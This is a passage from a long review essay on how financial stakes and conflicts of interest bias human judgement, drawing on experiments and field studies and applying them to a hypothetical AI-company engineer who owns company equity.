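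In 2009, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found that people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity afterwards, but one of their main experiments had only 46 participants. Three later attempts to replicate their findings failed, including one with more than 900 people. In a different experiment with 5,091 people, those who recalled doing something moral reported stronger intentions to help others than those who recalled something immoral or neutral. Moral licensing predicts the opposite, although people don't always act on the intentions they report.

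Licensing may depend on having an audience. Researchers who combined more than 100 experiments found a substantial effect when someone observed the good deed, but only a slight one when nobody did. If that is right, people relax their standards mainly because they have proved themselves to others. A private diary entry should then have little effect on the engineer, while an admission to a friend might have somewhat more.

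### The disclosure result without moral licensing

We can use the reported averages and spreads to put the effect of disclosure on the same scale as these estimates. The extra exaggeration after a disclosure is then about d = 0.7 in the coin-jar study, 0.45 in the house study and 0.65 in the first dot experiment. These figures are rough, and published effects from small experiments are often too large. But if licensing adds no more than 0.18, it would account for at most about a quarter to two-fifths of the increase, depending on the study.

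If doing good does little to license doing harm, most of the increase in biased advice after disclosure would need another explanation. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, or they may think that a warned listener can look after himself, which experiments on unrelated good deeds do not test. The finding that disclosure can make advice worse could therefore still hold. It applies best to advisers who cannot avoid the conflict, whose exaggeration is hard to prove, and who gain if the listener follows their advice. An employee of an AI company who discloses her equity while assuring a legislator that the company is careful may be in much the same position, though no experiment has tested this.

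There is much less reason to think that a private admission would make the engineer more biased, because she has no listener to outmanoeuvre or warn, and licensing without an audience seems slight at best. But there is also little reason to think it would make her less biased, since warnings about bias did not help in the bargaining experiments. She would still have to write down what is wrong with her reasons for staying.

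## Experiments in which people are paid to favour one conclusion

In the disclosure experiments, advisers who gained from a high guess mostly knew they were exaggerating. If money only ever changed what people said, the engineer could praise her company in public and still know what she really thought of it. To test whether a stake also changes what people believe, researchers give them a reason to favour one conclusion and then pay them for a private opinion only if it is accurate.

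### Learning the commission before or after the evidence

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client. The adviser's commission depended on which one she recommended, and the researchers varied when she learned this. Advisers who knew about the commission before they evaluated the investments gave biased advice more often than those who learned of it afterwards. Both groups knew about the commission by the time they advised the client, so greed alone should have affected them equally. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that self-deception helped advisers take the money and still think of themselves as ethical.

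Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, varied the order again in a game where anyone can calculate the right advice. Product A was an urn of five balls, three worth $2 and two worth nothing. Product B had four $2 balls if its quality was high and two if it was low, and high and low quality were equally likely. The client would receive the value of one ball from the product he chose. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B and earned $0.15 if she recommended the product that carried the commission.

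Before the draw, both products are worth $1.20 on average. If the ball from B is worth nothing, the chance that B is low quality rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, and B's average value falls to $1.00. If the ball is worth $2, the chance that B is high quality rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent, and its average value rises to $1.33. An adviser whose commission was on the worse product could therefore gain 15 cents by recommending it. A client who followed that advice would lose an average of 20 cents if the ball was worth nothing and 13 cents if it was worth $2. Most clients, 84 per cent, followed the advice they were given.

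The first experiment had 299 online participants. When the commission was on the worse product, 79 per cent of advisers who saw the commission first recommended that product, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the ball first. When the commission was on the better product, the order made almost no difference (89 and 86 per cent). In another version, the commission and the ball appeared on the same screen, and advisers behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. The evidence reduced the bias only when advisers took it in before they knew which product carried the commission.

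The better order limited the bias but did not remove it. A clear majority of those who saw the ball first still recommended the product that was worse for the client and better for themselves.

### Advisers who choose what to see first

In a larger experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let about 5,900 advisers choose whether to see the ball or the commission first. About 700 of them reported working in finance, insurance or law. When the choice was free, 55 per cent of these professionals and 45 per cent of the others chose to see the ball first. Thirty per cent still chose the ball first when doing so cost a third of the commission, and 41 per cent chose the commission first when that cost the same amount.

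Many of them seem to have understood what the order would do. Of the professionals who asked for the ball first, 53 per cent said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7 per cent of those who asked for the commission first. Outsiders could predict the effect too. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia asked other participants to choose an order for an adviser. When these participants would earn money if the adviser took the commission, 58 per cent had her see the commission first, compared with 44 per cent when they would earn money if she gave the client the better advice.

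Advisers had a 75 per cent chance of getting the order they wanted, so the researchers could compare advisers who wanted the same order but saw different ones. Among those who wanted to see the ball first, advisers who saw the commission first were 9 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who saw the ball first, so wanting to be fair did not fully protect them from the influence of the commission.

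Advisers who wanted to learn about the commission first were also about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid it if they got their wish. Some philosophers, including Alfred Mele, have argued that deliberate attempts at self-deception should tend to fail because the person knows what she is doing. These advisers had chosen the order that made self-serving advice easier, and it still had that effect. This result counts against the argument only if the advisers were deceiving themselves, which their stated beliefs leave in doubt.

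### How far the advisers' beliefs moved

After making a recommendation, advisers estimated the chance that product B was low quality. They earned another $0.15 for choosing the right ten-point range and also gave an exact percentage. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia compared how far advisers' estimates moved from 50 per cent with how far they should have moved under Bayes's rule. On their scale, 1 is a full response to the evidence and 0 is no response.

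Everyone responded too little to the evidence, and they responded least when it counted against the commission. Among advisers who got their preferred order, the average response was 0.31 when the ball counted against the commission and 0.38 when the ball supported it. When the ball counted against the commission, the average was 0.27 among those who chose to see the commission first and 0.35 among those who chose to see the ball first.

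Converted into percentages, these differences in belief are small. For a worthless ball, the correct odds that B is low quality are 3 to 1, and a response of strength β gives odds of 3^β to 1. Responses of 0.27 and 0.35 therefore correspond to beliefs of about 57 and 59 per cent, when the right answer is 75. The two groups differed by about 20 percentage points in how often they recommended the product that paid them a commission, but by only about two in what they believed. Product A is the better advice whenever B is more likely than not to be low quality, so the average belief in both groups still favoured A. Many advisers who recommended B for the commission probably knew, or could have worked out, that A was better for the client.

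Some advisers may have ignored the ball, stayed at 50 per cent and seen nothing wrong with either recommendation, which an average would not show. Advisers may also have distorted a belief that nobody measured, such as whether it is wrong to take a 15-cent commission at a stranger's expense. But on the evidence available, the stake in this game changed what people said much more than what they believed about the product. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call the evidence that the order distorted beliefs suggestive but weak.

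### Valuing a company for a client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, used accounting problems, which leave much more room for interpretation than judging one ball from an urn. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases that the official rules did not settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the second.

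The auditors' own valuations also tended to favour the company, but less clearly. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives an 8 per cent probability of such a gap arising by chance, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 5 per cent. No money depended on the answers, and the auditors gave no separate private opinion, so this experiment can't show whether they believed what they wrote. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

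To test private beliefs, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them, and all four received the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

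Agents for the seller privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and agents for the buyer at $9.8 million. They had good reason to drop their client's point of view at this stage, but didn't. They also underestimated how much their role had affected them. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the professors'.

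In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9 and gained nothing from a high or low price. Sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $5.2 million more than buyers' agents did. The private valuations of the buyers and sellers, who did profit from the price, differed by $7.4 million. Moore and colleagues did not test whether this gap was larger than the one between the agents, but the comparison suggests that taking a side accounts for much of the bias and that a personal stake may add to it.

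The agents had already given public advice, so they may have chosen private figures that matched it to look consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that it would affect working professionals even more, because people often change their private beliefs to match what they have said in public. Similarly, the engineer might find it hard to privately doubt a claim about her company that she makes to job candidates every week.

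### Experts who think one side has hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to do a task from their ordinary work. The experts all read the same offenders' files and scored how dangerous each man was on two standard scales. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

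Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was d = 0.85, meaning a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time. The differences were generally larger on the scale that relies on the expert's judgement of an offender's personality than on the one based mostly on facts such as his age and previous convictions. This fits Butler's view that people deceive themselves most easily where a standard is vague.

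The experiment compared scores that experts gave as part of the job, so some may have knowingly skewed them to please a client. It is better evidence that professional training fails to prevent the bias than that the experts believed their own scores. It is also uncomfortably similar to the engineer's case if her job includes judging how dangerous a model is, because she always knows which company hired her.

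### Debaters who argue a side picked at random

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as that the European Union's freedom of movement is regrettable, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed debaters just before and just after each debate, collecting 4,854 surveys on 19 motions.

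Debaters estimated the chance that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. For the motion on free movement, the statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Because their own debate was excluded, they were judging the strength of the case rather than their own skill.

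The researchers rewarded accuracy with a chance to win a prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r/100)²

Here r is the percentage the debater reports, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. She does best by reporting what she believes. For example, if she thinks a statement is 60 per cent likely to be true and reports 60, her overall chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 76 per cent. If she exaggerates to 80, the chance falls to 72 per cent.

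Before anyone had spoken, debaters believed more of the facts that suited their side and were more confident in its case. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen debater would view their own side's position more favourably than a randomly chosen opponent would about 57 per cent of the time. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, and their choices showed only weak signs of bias. An hour of listening to the other side did not noticeably reduce the bias, although debaters could list more of the opposing arguments afterwards.

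On average, these effects were about a fifth as large as those in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked especially divisive topics, or that journals favoured large effects. Bias in a workplace is therefore likely to be smaller than in the laboratory, though perhaps persistent. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias about the facts but were just as overconfident in their side's case.

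Debaters whose opinions matched their assigned side also received higher scores from the judges. This gives some support to von Hippel and Trivers's theory that self-deception helps people persuade others. Schwardmann and van der Weele found something similar in an earlier experiment, described in *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). Participants who were told they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test became more confident that they had, even when betting on it. The researchers also raised some people's confidence, which made them more persuasive through both what they said and how they behaved.

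### Goods and shares assigned at random

The engineer does not represent a buyer or seller, but she owns part of the company she is judging. In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) compared how people changed their opinion of a good's quality when they owned it and when they did not. If owners simply believed what they wished, good news should have raised their opinion more than it raised other people's, and bad news should have lowered it less.

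Hartzmark and colleagues found that owners overreacted to both good and bad news about an item they owned. After good news they were more optimistic than people who did not own the item, and after bad news they were more pessimistic. Non-owners came close to the correct Bayesian response. Owners paid more attention to news about what they owned and then read too much into it.

This is the best experimental evidence against assuming that the engineer's shares must make her think well of her company. A frightening test result might alarm her more than it alarms an outsider. But owning the good raised no moral question. If a bad report threatens the engineer's belief that she is doing right, as well as the value of her shares, she has a reason to dismiss it that these owners lacked.

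Owning shares may also change a person's values. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo randomly assigned people from a national sample in England to different conditions and gave them substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right in their views on merit, personal responsibility, equality and policy. The researchers measured these views with survey questions, which have no correct answers to reward, so participants could have misreported their views without losing money.

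The investors had little to gain from changing their minds, because their opinion of inequality could not raise the price of their shares. Margalit and Shayo attribute the shift to investors becoming more familiar with markets and less distrustful of them. An engineer who owns shares in her company could similarly start following its valuation and gradually come to see the industry as normal. Her shares would then have changed her moral outlook, but not by making her want a particular answer.

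### Larger stakes and payment for accuracy

Several of these experiments varied what people stood to gain from a particular answer or from being accurate.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saccardo and Serra-Garcia | Raised all the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold | No significant change in the effect of seeing the commission first |
| Saccardo and Serra-Garcia | Set the commission at 1, 15 or 30 cents | 13, 41 and 44 per cent paid 5 cents to see the commission first |
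| Moore and colleagues | Gave agents a flat fee, pay tied to the client's success, or a chance of future business | No significant difference in the bias of private valuations |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 | No significant reduction in bias |

These results fit Engel and Glöckner's finding that a larger reward for accuracy did not remove their mock lawyers' bias. But most of the tests were weak. Only 110 people played for stakes a hundred times higher, and not all of them faced a conflict of interest. Moore and colleagues divided only 56 agents between two sides and three kinds of pay, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The 13 per cent who paid 5 cents to learn about a 1-cent commission can't have done it for the money, so some of the people who paid in the other conditions may also have been curious or careless.

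Even the €50 prize gave debaters little reason to be accurate. In the example above, exaggerating from 60 to 80 per cent lowers the chance of winning by 4 percentage points, an expected loss of €2 with the large prize and 20 cents with the small one. The researchers also paid out only one report at each prize level, although the debaters had made many. A person whose livelihood depended on being right might do better, but the engineer's livelihood does not depend on it.

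We can't tell from this evidence how a life-changing stake affects belief. Even a hundred times 15 cents is only $15, and Saccardo and Serra-Garcia leave open whether their results would hold for experts with much more to gain. The bias measured in the laboratory therefore can't simply be multiplied by the size of the engineer's equity. But a small shareholding can't be assumed harmless, because agents with no stake in the price were still biased towards their clients.

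### An order that an employee can't restore

Two experiments on advisers show that learning the incentive only after judging the evidence limits self-serving advice. The 1995 motorcycle experiment had a similar result, but the effect shrank in a replication. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia provide stronger evidence because they found the effect both when they imposed the order and, in a much larger sample, among people with the same preference about the order. However, the small shifts in belief they measured suggest that judging the evidence first may work partly by making it harder for people to ignore what they already know.

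An adviser who asked to see the ball first knew that one product would pay her, but not which one. The engineer has known from the start which company issues her shares, so she can't reread the arguments about AI risk as someone who doesn't know which answers would let her keep her job. Moore and colleagues tried something close to this by asking their agents to set their role aside and offering to pay them if they succeeded, but it did not work. If the engineer recused herself from a decision, her bias would not affect it, but she would still lack an independent opinion.

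She can still use the better order for smaller questions whose convenient answer she doesn't yet know. For example, her team could decide whether a safety test is a good measure of danger before anyone sees how the company's model scored. If they waited, they would have a reason to find fault with the test if the score was bad and to trust it if the score was good. No experiment here tested this in an AI company, but the situation resembles the advice game, since the team doesn't yet know which answer to prefer. She can't use this order to judge whether she should have taken the job, because she knew which answer would pay before she began to ask the question.

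## Field data on professionals and on employees who own company stock

Unlike the participants in the experiments, mortgage traders and software engineers spend years on the questions they judge, and some invest their savings according to their opinions. But they chose their jobs, and people who believe in the work may be more likely to join and to stay, so if stake and belief are linked, the belief may have come first.

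### Mortgage traders who bought more houses

House prices in large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 per cent. Many people later suspected that the bankers who bundled mortgages into bonds, a business called securitisation, had seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by examining the bankers' own home purchases and sales. A house is a large part of most families' wealth, so anyone who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least not to buy another.

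The researchers picked 400 mid-level securitisation staff from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their property dealings through public records. They compared these staff with 400 share analysts, who worked for similar firms but did not cover housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practise property law.

In each year from 2004 to 2006, the securitisation staff sold slightly fewer homes than the analysts and bought more, so they did not leave the housing market early. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the securitisation staff made 12.1 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers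 could be.

To check whether the securitisation staff had planned to sell at the top of the market, Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return with what that person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had lowered the securitisation staff's returns by 2.7 percentage points more than it had lowered the analysts'. Among the securitisation staff, those at firms that issued mortgage bonds did 6 points worse than those at firms that bought them. If the issuers' staff knew that the bonds were bad, they did not use that knowledge to protect themselves.

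These people's salaries already depended on housing, so any who doubted the market should have wanted to own less of it personally. Their purchases averaged about $760,000, which gave them far more reason to be accurate than the debaters whom a €50 prize failed to sway. This is the best field evidence that insiders can sincerely hold a belief that their industry profits from, even when being wrong will cost them a lot of money.

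The study by Cheng and colleagues is much weaker evidence that the profit caused the belief. People who were optimistic about housing may have been drawn to mortgage work, and the comparison with analysts can't rule this out, because the analysts had chosen finance but not mortgages. The securitisation staff also had more to spend. Between the early 2000s and the boom, average income among home buyers rose by 37 per cent in their group and 16 per cent among the analysts. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the staff bought more cautiously relative to their income, but the income data were noisy, and they could not see whether anyone had hedged by betting against housing elsewhere. They also accept that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble, and that their tests can't show why the staff were unaware of it.

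The engineer can therefore take little reassurance from colleagues who back their optimism with their own money. If they turn down better-paid work elsewhere to keep their shares, that shows they believe what they say about the company's prospects. It doesn't show they are right, since the mortgage traders were sincere too.

### Bets on Google's deadlines

From 2005 to 2007, Google ran prediction markets in which employees traded on events such as whether a product would launch on time. A share in an outcome paid one unit of play money if the outcome occurred and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.46 amounted to a forecast of 46 per cent. Each quarter, traders exchanged their winnings for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes.

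Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google employees trading in prediction markets overpriced outcomes that were good for the company by an average of 10 percentage points. In markets with only two outcomes, the better one for Google traded at 46 per cent. Buyers' losses imply that it came true only about 20 per cent of the time, weighting each market by its number of trades. Only 1,463 people took part, and they were disproportionately programmers, so they were not typical employees.

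*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a later and fuller analysis, traced the optimism to bets on whether projects would finish on schedule. Bets on demand and product quality showed no clear bias, and bets on outside news tended to be pessimistic. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success.

They may have done so for show, because Google displayed the prices on the front page of its internal website, and a team that bet against its own deadline would have looked bad. But employees bet very pessimistically on at least one goal, hiring a senior executive, which the company failed to do for six quarters in a row. A manager joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" in that betting.

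The traders' optimism also rose and fell with Google's share price. On a day when the stock gained 2 per cent, a fairly ordinary gain, traders priced the good outcomes 3 to 4 points higher than usual. Selection can't easily explain this, because a company does not change its staff overnight. A greater stake could explain the rise, but the effect disappeared within two days, while the extra wealth would have lasted. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to company-wide mood swings. They had no data on how much stock each trader held, so they could not test whether larger shareholders were more optimistic.

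New employees at Google were more optimistic than colleagues who had been there longer. This may be because people join companies whose prospects they overrate, or because the new staff, most of whom came straight from university, mistook Google's targets for forecasts. The company advised teams to set goals they would meet only 65 per cent of the time. The bias faded over the two and a half years, as experienced traders with good records bet against the optimists and unsuccessful traders dropped out.

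Google's longest-serving staff were less optimistic than their colleagues, at least about deadlines, though we might expect the opposite if believers stayed and doubters left. But the Google traders found out every quarter whether they had been right, unlike the engineer, who may never find out.

Employees are not always optimistic about their own company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied Koch Industries, an American materials firm where employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices and elections. They found almost no overall bias. Koch's traders underestimated Republican success, even though the firm's owners are well-known supporters of the party. Ford's employees overestimated how much focus groups would like new car features, but data from Ford's prediction market could not distinguish optimism from a general preference for buying over selling.

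Cowgill had an interest of his own because he had helped set up Google's markets as an employee and received financial support after he left. The paper's finding of bias is not especially flattering to Google, but its main conclusion, that the markets forecast well, may be.

### Companies that pay optimists in stock

People who receive equity could already be optimistic. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation*, Bergman and Jenter (2005) started from the fact that economists struggle to explain with standard theory why companies give stock options to junior staff. An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises.

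Options give employees of a large company little incentive to work harder. In a hypothetical company where 5,000 employees own a tenth of the equity in equal parts, an employee who raises the company's value by $100,000 adds $2 to her own stake. Company equity is also a poor way for employees to hold savings, because they could lose their jobs and their savings in the same collapse. Bergman and Jenter argue that employees should therefore value it well below what an outside investor would pay, which makes it an expensive way for the company to pay them.

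A company can gain by paying employees in options if they overestimate its stock, because they will then accept options in place of a larger amount of cash. Employees of a public company could buy ordinary shares instead, so the company profits from their optimism only if they prefer options to shares or if the market overprices the shares too. Consistent with this account, Bergman and Jenter found that companies gave options widely when their employees were likely to be too optimistic about the stock.

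Companies may also grant options to keep staff or save cash, and a company whose stock has done well may have both optimistic employees and many reasons to grant options. But if the account is partly right, employees with more equity would be more optimistic on average even if owning it had not changed their views. The experiments that assigned goods and shares at random avoid this problem.

### Stock options and whistleblowers

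Stock options may give an employee a strong reason to keep quiet about false accounts, even if they give her almost no reason to work harder. Her effort barely affects the share price, but her report to a regulator can sharply lower it. Suppose the employee in the example has 5,000 options to buy shares at $20, and false accounts are holding the price at $30. Her options are worth $50,000. If she exposes the accounts and the price falls to $18, they are worth nothing.

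*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looked for this effect in companies that had broken financial reporting rules. The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Posner (2016), a lawyer who summarised it. On average, these companies granted ordinary employees options on 2.17 per cent of their shares before the misreporting, 2.49 per cent during it and 1.67 per cent after the violations came out. A control group of companies granted 1.62 per cent during the period of misreporting.

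Fortune (2017) reported that the misreporting companies issued 14 per cent more options than companies not accused of wrongdoing. That figure seems to be the increase over the misreporting companies' own earlier grants. The difference from the control group is about 54 per cent.

During the misreporting, companies where no employee spoke up granted options on 2.44 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.37 per cent at companies where one did. Employees at the companies without whistleblowers also held more options in total, covering 6.14 per cent of the shares, compared with 3.47 per cent at the others.

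Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet. Posner notes that they concede their evidence is "circumstantial", because they could not observe why employees did or did not report. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees that the evidence is circumstantial, adds that it is "puzzling in several respects", and calls for research to rule out other explanations.

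Other explanations are possible. The misreporting companies were already granting more options before the violations than the control group did later, so they may have been the kind of company that pays in options. A company that treats its staff badly might grant them little equity and also make them angry enough to report its misconduct. Some frauds are visible to many ordinary employees and others only to a few accountants, so the number of people who could report a fraud varies. The sample also leaves out frauds that were never discovered. If options helped keep those hidden, the study could understate the effect.

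In theory, too, owning stock could make employees either more or less willing to report fraud. A shareholder who plans to hold for many years wants fraud stopped before it grows, so stock could encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument and also cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, who found less whistleblowing with unrestricted stock than with restricted stock, which employees have to keep for a time. An employee who can sell next month gains from a short delay in reporting. The engineer's silence may therefore depend more on when she can sell her shares than on their total value.

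Employees in the misreporting study could have known that the accounts were false. The data can be explained without assuming that they deceived themselves, and their employers didn't need to persuade them of anything as long as they said nothing. Employers can also ask for silence in writing, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements.

Since August 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in eligible cases. This reward can outweigh an employee's stock options only if she knows about the fraud. Nearly all the cases that Call and colleagues studied predate the scheme, so their study can't show how well it works. The scheme would also be little help to an engineer who considers her company's lawful work too dangerous, because she has no violation to report.

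### Changed belief, silence and selection

Equity could make a workforce sound more favourable to its employer in three ways. Suppose that 50 of a company's 100 engineers think its work is too dangerous, and that a year after a large grant of shares about 80 per cent of the engineers speak well of it. Thirty doubters may have changed their minds. Thirty may still have doubts but no longer voice them. Or 38 may have left without being replaced, so that 50 of the remaining 62 engineers approve, although nobody's opinion has changed.

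A researcher could identify people who keep their doubts to themselves by offering everyone a private bet, and could detect selection by following the same people from before the stock grant and interviewing those who leave. None of these studies did all of this. The house purchases were private bets, but Cheng and colleagues had no record of what the traders believed before they entered the business. The Google data show daily changes in opinion but not how much stock each person owned. Call and colleagues measured employees' stock but had no data on what those employees believed.

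Of the possible effects of equity, employees' silence has the most direct support, because only the misreporting study links the size of their holdings to what they later did. That link is a correlation with several rival explanations. For changes in belief, the field data are weaker evidence than the experiments. They show that insiders can sincerely hold mistaken beliefs that suit their industry and lose money as a result, but not that their pay caused those beliefs.

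Selection almost certainly happens, since people choose their employers, and it could account for much of the optimism in these studies. Equity's effect on selection is less clear. Bergman and Jenter's results suggest that optimists are more likely to receive options, but they don't show that equity decides who stays. Unvested shares might even keep doubters at a company they would otherwise leave, making its staff more sceptical in private than they would be without the grant.

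Silence can also change beliefs. If the engineer's colleagues keep quiet about their doubts to protect the value of their shares, she will hear more agreement than there is and may reasonably take it as evidence that the work is safe.

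## What people report about their own bias

The simplest way to find out whether shares have changed the engineer's mind would be to ask her. She may look for signs that the money influenced her, find none, and honestly answer that it doesn't affect her. How useful her answer is as evidence depends on how often a biased person would say the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that owning shares in a company biases half of its employees. Of the biased half, 80 per cent notice nothing. Of the unbiased half, 90 per cent notice nothing and 10 per cent wrongly think the shares affect them. An employee who reports noticing nothing then has a 47 per cent chance of being biased (0.8/(0.8 + 0.9)), barely below the 50 per cent before she spoke. An employee who says the shares affect her has a 67 per cent chance (0.2/(0.2 + 0.1)), so on these figures an admission is more informative than a denial.

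Earlier experiments suggest that many biased people are barely aware of their bias. Agents who valued a company on behalf of its buyer hardly noticed how much their role had swayed them, and bargainers who had read about self-serving bias still seemed to think they were immune.

### Doctors and drug company gifts

Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, asked 117 residents (doctors in training) about gifts and promotion from drug companies, and 105 replied. Sixty-one per cent said promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 per cent believed other physicians were similarly unaffected.

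If "other physicians" means doctors like the residents, these answers can't both be right on average, because each resident is one of the "others" to her colleagues. Suppose there were 100 residents, 61 of whom said they were unaffected. If all 61 were right, then a typical colleague was unaffected too, and most residents misjudged their colleagues. If a typical colleague was influenced, then fewer than 50 residents were unaffected, and at least 11 of the 61 were wrong. Any one resident who denied being influenced may still have been right.

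The contradiction is weaker if the residents had older doctors in mind, or meant only that some physicians are influenced. But their behaviour gives some reason to doubt how well they knew themselves. All 13 who considered conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them, and all 18 who objected to pens had accepted pens. The residents' principles were a poor guide to what they accepted, though this doesn't show that a pen changes what a doctor prescribes. More than two-thirds agreed that hospitals may set rules on contact with industry, perhaps because they thought their colleagues needed such rules.

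### The bias blind spot

The residents' answers fit a wider pattern. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. They may have had good reason to think they reasoned better than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, to 5.05 against 5.85, but was still unlikely to be due to chance. A survey of 76 airport travellers had a similar result.

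One of the eight biases was letting self-interest affect one's view of the greater good, which is the engineer's problem. The first group of students thought they did this less than the average American does. The second group compared themselves with classmates, and the gap on this item was not statistically significant. With a sample of 30, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, but these surveys are better evidence of a blind spot for biases in general than for this one.

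Explaining a bias to people did little to make them see it in themselves. Of 91 students who rated their own characters, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 thought they had been too generous to themselves, while 13 per cent thought they had been too modest.

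In these studies, the researchers didn't know how biased any particular student was. They had a better indication in a study of 20 pairs of students who took a bogus test of social intelligence. They told one randomly chosen student in each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the better score thought the test more valid. Students in those pairs then rated how much the scores had influenced their own and their partner's opinions of the test, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they gave their partner 4.30 and themselves 3.57. But this difference came almost entirely from successful students judging partners who had failed, and it was not significant when the researchers asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead.

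The samples were small, but the main finding has held up. Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated it in preregistered experiments, the largest with 621 participants, as Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) note in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Mandel and colleagues found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people.

Pronin and colleagues found no gap between how people rated themselves and others on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, which people tend to notice in themselves sooner or later. That result did not hold in the larger replication samples, where people claimed to have less of these faults than others, although the gap was about a third as large as the one for biases (d = 0.34 compared with 1.00).

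### Introspection and behaviour

Pronin and Kugler argued in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) that people look for bias in themselves by introspection but judge other people by what they do. In one of their experiments, participants judging themselves relied more on searching their minds for suspect thoughts and motives, while those judging others relied more on how people generally behave.

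This would explain the blind spot, because a sincere bias usually involves no suspect thought that a person could notice. In their research review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn conclude that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes involved in attitudes. If the engineer looks for greed and finds none, she has good evidence that she isn't lying, but very little evidence about whether she would have read the same arguments differently without her shares.

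According to a review by Pronin (2006), *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, the blind spot persists even when people receive a detailed account of what another person was thinking, so having more access to their own thoughts than to anyone else's may not fully explain it. The blind spot disappeared when people were taught how little introspection reveals, but Pronin left open whether they then tried to correct their judgements. The engineer could admit that she is as likely to be biased as her colleagues and still give the same estimate of the risk.

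A serious alternative to the introspection account is that participants may simply be repeating what researchers have just told them. Researchers usually tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask how strongly the average person shows it. This information tells participants nothing about themselves in particular. If they are repeating it, their ratings of others should mostly fall above the middle of the scale and vary less than their ratings of themselves. Mandel and colleagues tested three explanations and found the most support for this one. They also knew of no earlier replication of Pronin and Kugler's result.

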